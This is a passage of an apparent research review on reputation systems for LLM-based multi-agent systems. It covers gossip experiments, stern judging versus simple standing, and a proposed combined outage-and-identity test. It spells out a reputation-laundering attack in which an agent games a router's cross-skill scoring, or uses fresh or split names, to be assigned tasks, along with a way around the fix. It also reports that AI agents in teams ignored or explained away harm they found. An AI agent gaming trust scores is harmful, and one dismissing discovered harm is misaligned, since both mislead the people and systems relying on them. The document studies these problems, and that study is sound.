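Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave each of 20 agents its own private records. Half had instructions to be selfish and half to be altruistic. After a deal, an agent updated its opinion of its partner, decided whether to keep the connection, and could gossip to one listener of its choice. The listener judged the gossip's credibility partly by the gossiper's reputation. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents with the full system cooperated 93 percent of the time, compared with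 9 percent for agents with neither reputations nor gossip. Removing only the gossip reduced cooperation to 90 percent, while removing only the reputations reduced it to 46 percent.

In this small group, agents relied mostly on their own experience. In another of Ren and colleagues' games, about saving energy, about 90 percent of the gossip they analyzed was positive. Agents punished mainly by cutting connections, which protects the agent that cuts them but doesn't warn anyone else, so a newcomer's victims would each have to learn about its behavior separately.

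Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, did consider new and multiple names, but they ran no agents. They used logged results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a test of tasks in everyday apps, and calculated which agent a router would choose for each skill. If an agent has few results in one skill, the router borrows results from related skills at a tenth of the usual weight. An attacker that has completed one note-taking task and never attempted a phone task therefore gets a phone score of

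(0.1 × 1) / 0.1 = 1,

which is perfect. The weight cancels out, so reducing it further doesn't help. In their test, the router sent phone tasks to the attacker. The gap in competence between the best available agent and the chosen one, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.94. The attack also worked under a fresh name, and when the attacker divided its record among up to six names. Xia and Wang call this reputation laundering, but the attacker earned its record itself, so it differs from pseudonym laundering.

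Xia and Wang's remedy is to borrow no reputation from other skills when an agent has no results in the skill being judged. This stopped the single attacker and the attacker using a fresh name. An attacker could get around it by deliberately failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking tasks. The study covers only work that a program can check, which they say excludes services such as translation.

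| Study | Agents | Who learns about a deal | Can names change or multiply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 9 in the donation game | Everyone, through the witness's message | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 | The next donor, up to three steps back | No |
| Ren and colleagues | 20 | The two partners and sometimes one listener | No |
| Xia and Wang | 14, plus attackers | A router that reads all results | Yes, in calculations |

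### When agents see different events

ALIGN's shared log avoids a problem that private records create. The eight successful rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified assume that everyone agrees on each member's reputation. Hilbe and colleagues (2018) are among the researchers who extended the theory to private and noisy judgments (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026, *The Reciprocity Gradient*). According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, simulations with private, scarce and incomplete information suggest that the eight rules no longer work as they do with public reputations.

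Suppose Mal cheats someone, and Ada and Cleo know about it but Ben doesn't. When Cleo then refuses to help Mal, Ada still thinks well of her, but Ben now thinks badly of her, as the American observers did of the European agents when the network split. If Dov meets Cleo next, how Ada and Ben judge him depends on the rule they use. Under stern judging, a donor earns a good reputation by helping good members or refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Under simple standing, only refusing a good member is wrong.

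| Rule and Dov's decision | Ada's opinion of Dov | Ben's opinion of Dov |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging, Dov helps Cleo | Good | Bad |
| Stern judging, Dov refuses Cleo | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing, Dov helps Cleo | Good | Good |
| Simple standing, Dov refuses Cleo | Bad | Good |

Under stern judging, Ada and Ben disagree about Dov whatever he does. After each deal, they disagree about the donor if they disagreed about the recipient, and agree about the donor otherwise. If members meet at random, the number they disagree about is as likely to rise as to fall. In a community of nine where they disagree about one member, there is a one-in-nine chance that they end up disagreeing about everybody, even if both see every later deal correctly. If one of them misreads deals, however rarely, they disagree about half the members on average in the long run.

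Simple standing is much more forgiving, because any act of help ends the disagreement about the helper. If donors help nine times in ten, no matter who asks, and one observer misreads one deal in a hundred, Ada and Ben will disagree about only about 1 percent of members.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* found that the eight rules recover from a single disagreement at different speeds. Missing observations mainly affected how quickly opinions settled and did not change the overall conclusion. The analysis starts from a community that already cooperates, so a network split for days might not recover the same way.

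Agents that use language could explain their refusals. Cleo could publish a message saying she refused Mal because he had cheated a customer on Tuesday, and Ben could check the claim. But in the standard version of ALIGN's donation game, only the recipient writes about a deal, so Mal would describe Cleo's refusal. The test with the greedy agent avoided this problem because that agent stayed silent. Letting donors write messages would allow Cleo to defend herself, but the same change ruined cooperation with three models.

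### Whether agents check and report unprompted

ALIGN's software prompts the witness to write a message after every encounter. Agents working for real principals would have to decide whether to write one, and mostly strangers would benefit.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, provide indirect evidence that many agents would not bother to police one another. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs that no program could meet together. Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents with all five Anthropic models tested. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model,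 35 or 36 points with two others, and 1 to 5 points with the remaining two.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety usually did. This worked best when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements.

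These agents shared a goal and had no reputations to protect, so the experiment doesn't measure gossip. But the same habits would weaken the observation and reporting steps of reputation enforcement. A marketplace might make one party to each deal responsible for reporting on it, as ALIGN does.

Refusing the right partners is also hard to learn by trial and error, because the reward for a refusal comes much later, through other agents' opinions. Lin and colleagues trained simple agents, not language models, to play a donation game in an established community. Four existing training methods produced agents that treated everyone alike in every setting where they should have distinguished between partners. Lin and colleagues' method, which estimates how each action will change other agents' behavior, reached 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. Language models start with an advantage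 because their training text includes material about reputation.

### A combined test

None of these experiments combines a loss of agents, messages or memory partway through a run with attackers who change or multiply their names. Some come close to testing such a loss. Ren and colleagues removed gossip or reputations, but for whole runs. Zhu and colleagues also ran whole donation games without the agents' notes to themselves. Kimi-K2 and Qwen agents then stopped helping altogether, while the other six models helped at least 97 percent of the time. Vallinder and Hughes erased donation histories between games, but they erased everyone's at once and gave no agent a chance to exploit the loss.

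A combined test could extend ALIGN's donation game to 24 agents and 23 rounds, so that each pair still meets once. Agents would consult the log through a lookup tool. Researchers could make the tool fail in rounds 9 to 14 while deals continued. Reporting would be optional and would slightly reduce the reporter's payoff. The test would cross four states of the records with four rules about names, giving 16 conditions.

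| Records in rounds 9 to 14 | Names available to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Readable | One fixed name per agent |
| Unreadable, then restored | A fresh name whenever it likes |
| Erased for good | Extra names that only post reports |
| Split into two copies that disagree | The name of an honest agent that has left |

The attacker should control three of the 24 agents in every condition, so that adding false identities doesn't also add chances to cheat. Simple programs that always fail open or always fail closed should play the same games, to test whether the language models' judgment improves on a fixed rule.

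In theory, a six-round outage in the unreadable condition should do little harm when names are fixed and considerably more when they are free. With ALIGN's payoffs, an agent with a fixed name gains by cheating during a known outage only if the outage covers about 80 of its turns as recipient, while one turn is enough if names are free.

The main measure would be how often honest agents help one another. Suppose this is 95 percent normally, 90 percent with an outage alone and 85 percent with false identities alone. If the two effects add up, the rate with both should be 80 percent. A rate of 50 percent would mean that each problem makes the other much worse. The researchers should also record what the attacker earns, how often agents turn away honest veterans and newcomers, and what share of cheating its victims report. After each round, they could privately ask every agent whom it trusts,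 to see whether their opinions are diverging.

The results would suggest resilience if the combined loss were close to the sum of the separate losses, the attacker earned less than honest agents, and helping returned to its earlier level after round 14. Frequent helping alone would not be enough, because a model as generous as GPT-4o mini would help the attacker too. Cooperation that stayed low after the records came back, or survived only because agents refused every newcomer, would count against resilience.

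Five runs per condition would be too few when runs tend to end in either full cooperation or none. Researchers would need about 32 runs per condition, or 512 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 60 percent in the share of runs that end in cooperation. At the $10.21 per run that Vallinder and Hughes paid with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole test would cost around $5,200 for one model.
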